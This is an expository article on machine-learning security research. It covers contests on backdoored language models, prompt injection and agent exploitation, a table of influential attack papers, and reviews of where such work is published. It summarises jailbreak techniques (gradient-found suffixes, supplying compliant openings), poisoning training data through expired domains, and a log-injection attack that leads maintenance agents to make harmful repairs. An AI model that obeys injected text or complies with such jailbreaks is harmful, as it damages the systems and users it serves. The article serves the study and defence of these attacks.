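The winner assumed that people had designed the triggers and chosen simple patterns, so they started the search from 35 shapes such as lines and square waves. This was a good guess about the organizers, but a real attacker could choose an odder pattern. Kotowski and colleagues also told participants each trigger's length, which someone inspecting a suspicious model would not usually know.

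In the Anti-BAD contest, teams had to stop language models from responding to hidden triggers, without seeing the training data. The score was the geometric mean of two percentages, which measured how well the model did its normal job and how well the team suppressed the backdoor. Getting 90 percent on each measure gave a score of 90, while getting 100 and 40 gave 63, so a team could not win by ruining the model. Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) reports that the winning team scored 91.0 and a model that had never had a backdoor scored 87.5. Teams submitted answers rather than repaired models, so the winner may have gained points by improving the answers to ordinary questions as well as by removing the backdoor.

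The third contest was for AI agents that find and exploit known flaws in software, including other agents. Each agent had 15 minutes and $10 of computing credit per task. Ten tasks were public and ten were hidden, and Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026) gives scores for the public tasks and for all 20. DeoGaze had the best public score, 4.9, but came third overall with 4.0, which implies a score of 3.1 on the hidden tasks. Lyraix AI scored 4.2 both on the public tasks and overall, and would have won on the hidden tasks alone. Some teams had evidently fitted their agents to the public tasks.

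### Independent attackers and artificial rules

The people who design a defense usually stop testing it when their own attacks fail. Competitions bring in hundreds of contestants who have prizes to win and no reason to want the defense to succeed. In 2024, many attackers correctly assumed that other teams had thought of the same defenses as they had.

Contestants attack whatever earns points. The 2024 contest tested defenses of one short string, and LLMail-Inject tested defenses of an assistant with one tool. A defense that does well in either may not protect an agent that edits files or makes payments. Contests also have time limits. Nobody beat the strongest defenses in LLMail-Inject's second phase, but a criminal can keep trying for longer than five weeks and can wait for a better attack to be published.

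Success rates also depend on where participants spend their time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by the company Gray Swan with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI security institutes. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded against all of them, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. A few skilled participants accounted for a large share of the successes. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text, which real attackers rarely can, but they had only one turn to act.

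Organizers have disagreed about how much to publish. Debenedetti and colleagues released every chat, all 44 defenses, and the software for running the contest. Abdelnabi and colleagues released 208,095 different attack texts with labels, the code, and all the defenses except Microsoft's classifier, whose output they published instead. They accepted that attackers could learn from the collection but thought defenders would gain more. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment but only 95 successful attacks, none of which worked on the companies' closed models. They gave the full set to the two government institutes, and gave each company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones.

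Restricting the data keeps criminals from getting working attacks, but other researchers then cannot fully check the results. Open data also lets developers train their models on the attacks, which makes a good score on them less meaningful. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models.

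## Who published where

Researchers can send an attack or defense paper to a security conference, a machine learning conference or a smaller venue that spans both fields, or they can just post it as a preprint. The evidence on how they choose is patchy. It consists of the histories of well-known papers, two reviews of papers accepted at security conferences, and the conferences' own lists of papers and chairs.

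### Sixteen influential papers

The table below covers sixteen papers that many later researchers built on, with at least one for each main kind of attack. The selection is a judgment rather than a ranking by citations, and other people would replace some of the papers. The table leaves out papers first published in 2026 because it is too early to tell which will matter.

At ECML PKDD 2013, Battista Biggio, Pavel Laskov and six colleagues presented a way to disguise malicious PDF files using gradients. Their attack only added material to a file, since removing something might break it. A few months later, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported on arXiv that changes too small to see made deep networks mislabel photographs, and that the same altered pictures often fooled other networks too. They presented the paper at ICLR 2014. Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors followed with a much faster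 attack at ICLR 2015.

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models that companies rent out by the query. For a simple kind of model, logistic regression, the confidence p that the service reports for an input x satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

Each answer from the model gives one linear equation in the secret weights w and b, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to recover a model with d features. Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference attacks on machine learning models the same year. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues improved the guarantee of randomized smoothing.

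Two of the papers come from groups led by Nicholas Carlini. One group extracted hundreds of memorized passages from the language model GPT-2. The other showed how to poison the image collections that companies use for training. These collections are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired. The researchers calculated that anyone could have spent $60 on domains and controlled 0.01 percent of the images in either of two large collections.

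Three more papers are about jailbreaks. Alexander Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses. A chatbot's training to be helpful can conflict with its training to refuse, and safety training does not cover every form a request can take, such as encoded text. Andy Zou and colleagues used the gradients of openly available models to find odd strings of characters that made those models comply, and the same strings worked on several companies' chatbots. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so an attacker who can supply a compliant opening often gets the rest.

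The last column shows the field in which the authors had mainly trained or published.

| Paper | First public version | Final venue | Authors' home field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, evasion at test time | September 2013, at the conference | ECML PKDD 2013 | Both |
| Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial examples in deep networks | December 2013 | ICLR 2014 | Machine learning |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, fast attack | December 2014 | ICLR 2015 | Machine learning |
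| Tramèr and colleagues, copying models | August 2016, at the conference | USENIX Security 2016 | Security |
| Carlini and Wagner, three new attacks | August 2016 | S&P 2017 | Security |
| Shokri and colleagues, membership inference | October 2016 | S&P 2017 | Security |
| Madry and colleagues, adversarial training | June 2017 | ICLR 2018 | Machine learning |
| Gu and colleagues, BadNets | August 2017 | NIPS workshop 2017, then a journal in 2019 | Security |
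| Athalye and colleagues, obfuscated gradients | February 2018 | ICML 2018 | Both |
| Cohen and colleagues, randomized smoothing | February 2019 | ICML 2019 | Machine learning |
| Carlini and colleagues, extracting training data | December 2020 | USENIX Security 2021 | Both |
| Carlini and colleagues, web-scale poisoning | February 2023 | S&P 2024 | Both |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues, indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | AISec 2023 | Security |
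| Wei and colleagues, why jailbreaks work | July 2023 | NeurIPS 2023 | Machine learning |
| Zou and colleagues, transferable jailbreaks | July 2023 | None (preprint only) | Both |
| Qi and colleagues, shallow safety training | June 2024 | ICLR 2025 | Both |

All five papers by machine learning researchers appeared at leading machine learning conferences. None of the five by security researchers did, though BadNets appeared at a NIPS workshop. Of the six by people from both fields, three appeared at machine learning conferences, two at security conferences and one at no venue. This is only a rough pattern, since the sixteen papers were hand-picked. The complaint that machine learning researchers ignored older work because it was published outside their field does not fully fit the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, which appeared at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference smaller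 than NeurIPS or ICML.

Only the prompt injection paper had a workshop as its final venue. BadNets had appeared only at a workshop for more than a year, and the paper by Zou and colleagues remained a preprint. Fourteen of the sixteen papers were public before appearing at any conference or workshop, and the web-scale poisoning paper was available 15 months before S&P took place.

Most work in the field now reaches readers as preprints. Waseda University hosts a list of 2,806 preprints from September 15, 2025 to September 1, 2026. A program trained on Carlini's earlier list of 13,697 entries selected them. It includes anything it scores at 40 percent or higher, so some entries don't belong, such as one on using machine learning to protect websites. But even if many entries are mistakes, someone who read only papers from the leading security conferences would miss most of the list.

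### Real attackers and the papers of 2019 to 2021

In July 2022, ten years after the first Dagstuhl week on the security of machine learning, researchers met there again to discuss the subject. Some of the people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess", according to the slides for a talk at the first SaTML (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). The talk presented *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper that grew out of the meeting. Six people from universities and companies wrote the paper, which combined case studies with a review of recent papers.

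Their first case study describes how Facebook stops spam. Facebook first checks whether a program is operating the account, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a spammer's. It examines the content of the post only after these checks, using the kind of deep network that researchers usually attack. An attack that needs thousands of queries would probably fail at the first check. A blocked spammer does not learn which check they failed and may get different responses to the same post.

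For the second, the researchers looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. A security company's detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them, until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). None of these tricks requires a gradient, though the researchers acknowledged they could not prove how any page was made.

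The sample would miss a highly successful adversarial example, because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about, and such an example would make the detector confident that the page was harmless. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The researchers also searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

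The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners needed 320 queries and the fourth-placed team 9,982. But the winning team, which had two members, finished on the 42nd and last day, while the person in third place finished on the 12th day with 608 queries. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries. By that measure the winners' attack took the least effort, although it may have taken the most human work. The number of days is also only a rough measure of that work, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others did.

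Apruzzese and colleagues went through all 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning systems or defenses against such attacks. They left out papers on collaborative, or *federated*, learning and papers that proposed no attack or defense. The next table gives the sums of their yearly figures.

| Conference | All papers | Attacks and defenses | Share |
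|---|---|---|---|
| NDSS | 264 | 9 | 3.4% |
| S&P | 303 | 12 | 4.0% |
| CCS | 466 | 29 | 6.2% |
| USENIX Security | 516 | 38 | 7.4% |
| Total | 1,549 | 88 | 5.7% |

Of the 88 papers, 72 percent were mainly about attacks, 52 percent were about evasion, and 89 percent covered only deep learning. Experiments on images appeared in 63 percent. Only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, the traditional subjects of these conferences. Just 20 percent included an experiment on a system in real use. More than a quarter did not mention costs, and only three gave the cost of an attack in dollars.

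The reviewers also recorded what the weakest attacker in each paper knows and can do. They calculated no trends from these answers because the scenarios differed too much to compare and researchers used the same terms for different attackers. One paper's "white-box" attacker, who knows the whole model but not its training data, matches another's "gray-box" attacker. But their table shows that in 58 of the 88 papers, or 66 percent, even the weakest attacker receives information beyond the model's final label, usually probabilities, that Facebook's spammers don't get. The share fell from 83 percent in 2019 (19 of 23 papers) to 54 percent in 2021 (22 of 41).

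The review weakens the idea that papers must be realistic to be accepted at security conferences. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes a "standard" threat model in the machine learning literature, in which a network counts as robust if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of altered test inputs. Security reviewers accepted many similar papers, which studied deep networks on images without the system around them. The review did not cover machine learning conferences, so it cannot show whether their papers were less realistic.

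Later work supports the complaint about threat models. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (USENIX Security, 2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners and found that researchers often give attackers more access than they would have in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. Its authors had a reason to stress this point, because they propose doing without burdensome defenses against such attacks.

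### Ten pitfalls in thirty security papers

The other review is about papers that use machine learning to solve security problems. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, presented at USENIX Security in 2022, checked 30 papers from the previous ten years, all from the four leading security conferences, for ten common mistakes:

- Data that does not represent the real problem (sampling bias).
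- Wrong or unstable labels.
- Training with information that would not be available in practice (data snooping).
- Learning from clues unrelated to the task.
- Tuning a system on the test data.
- Comparing it with too few or unsuitable alternatives.
- Unsuitable measures of performance.
- Ignoring how rare attacks are.
- Testing only in a laboratory.
- Ignoring attacks on the learning system itself.

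To see why the rarity of attacks matters, suppose a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless events. Given 10,000 harmless events and 100 attacks, it raises 99 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so more than half of its alarms are wrong.

Two people read each paper, and a third helped settle disputes. Every paper had at least three of the ten problems, at least in part. Sampling bias affected 90 percent and data snooping 73 percent. More than half had an unsuitable threat model, usually because a detector's designers had not considered that attackers would try to fool it. Arp and colleagues also asked the papers' authors for their opinion, and 49 of the 135 contacted replied. They agreed with 63 percent of the findings on average, and all accepted that at least one problem might affect their own paper.

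The researchers then measured how much such mistakes matter. They trained DREBIN, a well-known detector of malicious Android apps, on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96.4 percent of the malicious apps, but only 84.6 percent when both kinds came from Google's store. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where an app came from. Accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent because most of the apps were harmless, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

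Arp and colleagues chose the papers to cover many subjects, not at random, and included none from machine learning conferences, so the percentages do not describe all security papers and cannot be used to compare the two fields. They do show that security reviewers had trouble judging the machine learning in papers they accepted, and that many accepted a paper on a detector without asking how an attacker would respond to it. Security conferences have since kept publishing such criticism. NDSS accepted a paper for 2026 by Arp, Quiring and others on pitfalls in research on language model security.

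### Recent security programs

The share of attack and defense papers at security conferences has probably risen a lot since 2021. Of the first 59 titles in the NDSS Symposium's alphabetical list of 265 accepted papers for 2026, 12 (20 percent) are about attacks on a trained model, its training data or an application built on it, or about defenses against such attacks. This count excludes papers about using AI to find bugs or malware. The 12 include papers on jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection, backdoors and membership inference. Including a few borderline titles, such as one on disrupting the watermarks in machine-written text, would raise the share to about a quarter.

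If those 59 titles are typical, the share for the whole program is probably between 11 and 29 percent. Even 11 percent would be about three times the NDSS figure for 2019 to 2021. The two counts are not fully comparable, because Apruzzese and colleagues read the papers and excluded federated learning. That exclusion would remove one of the 12.

Five of the first 14 papers that USENIX lists from USENIX Security's first 2026 deadline are about attacks on models. Fourteen papers are too few for a useful percentage, but one of the five closely resembles ordinary security research. In it, Dario Pasquini and colleagues attack AI agents that maintain computer systems. The attacker sends requests that cause errors, and the system's logs record the errors along with a false explanation supplied by the attacker. The agent reads the logs, acts on the explanation and makes a repair that harms the system.

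CCS made the security and privacy of machine learning one of its ten tracks for 2026. No comparable count exists for the machine learning conferences. If just 2 percent of the 6,552 papers at ICML in 2026 were about attacks and defenses, that would be 131 papers, more than twice the estimate for NDSS.

### Chairs and reviewers

The people who run the security conferences increasingly work on these attacks. Nicolas Papernot, who helped found SaTML, is a program chair of S&P for 2027 with Michelle Mazurek, according to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Papernot held the same post in 2026 with Cristina Nita-Rotaru, and Alina Oprea was general chair (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Organizing Committee*). Oprea gave a keynote at DLS in 2022. Nita-Rotaru and Oprea also helped write one of the 12 NDSS papers, on protecting applications that use language models.

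The reviewers also overlap. The machine learning track of the ACM CCS 2026 program committee included David Freeman, Lorenzo Cavallaro and Johannes Kinder, all former editors of AISec's proceedings, as well as Apruzzese, Arp and Laskov. Konrad Rieck, a program chair of SaTML that year, reviewed for the network security track.

The leaders of AISec and SaTML have overlapped less. None of SaTML's program chairs in 2023, 2024 or 2026 is among the editors dblp lists for AISec from 2008 to 2024, although Papernot gave an AISec keynote.

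There is no sign of the same overlap among the leaders of the machine learning conferences. None of the general and program chairs listed in NeurIPS's *Organizing Committee* for 2025 has led any of these S&P or SaTML editions or edited AISec's proceedings. Neither have Tong Zhang, Alekh Agarwal and Miroslav Dudik, whom ICML's *Organizers* lists as chairs for 2026. This is not surprising, because attacks are a small part of the machine learning research these conferences cover. The overlap is instead among workshop organizers, such as Papernot, Tramèr and Bo Li.

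### Earlier versions or different work

The machine learning workshops often presented early versions of papers that later appeared at larger venues. The archival venues (AISec, SaTML and the full-paper track of DLS) mostly published separate work.

Some workshop papers were closely related to papers at the leading conferences but made separate contributions. Carlini and Wagner's AISec study of ten detectors used one of the attacks they had presented at S&P six months earlier. Quiring and Rieck's DLS paper on image scaling appeared in the same year as their group's USENIX Security paper on a defense.

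SaTML differs from the security conferences mainly in its wider scope. IEEE's call for the 2026 edition, for example, includes "trustworthy data curation". The content differs less for papers on attacks and defenses themselves. Apruzzese and colleagues presented their criticism of the field at SaTML, Arp and Grosse presented theirs at USENIX Security, and ICML published the re-evaluation of the ICLR defenses.

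SaTML's chairs could use the old reviews that authors attach to their submissions and count how many SaTML papers a larger conference had rejected first. They could publish the number without naming anyone.
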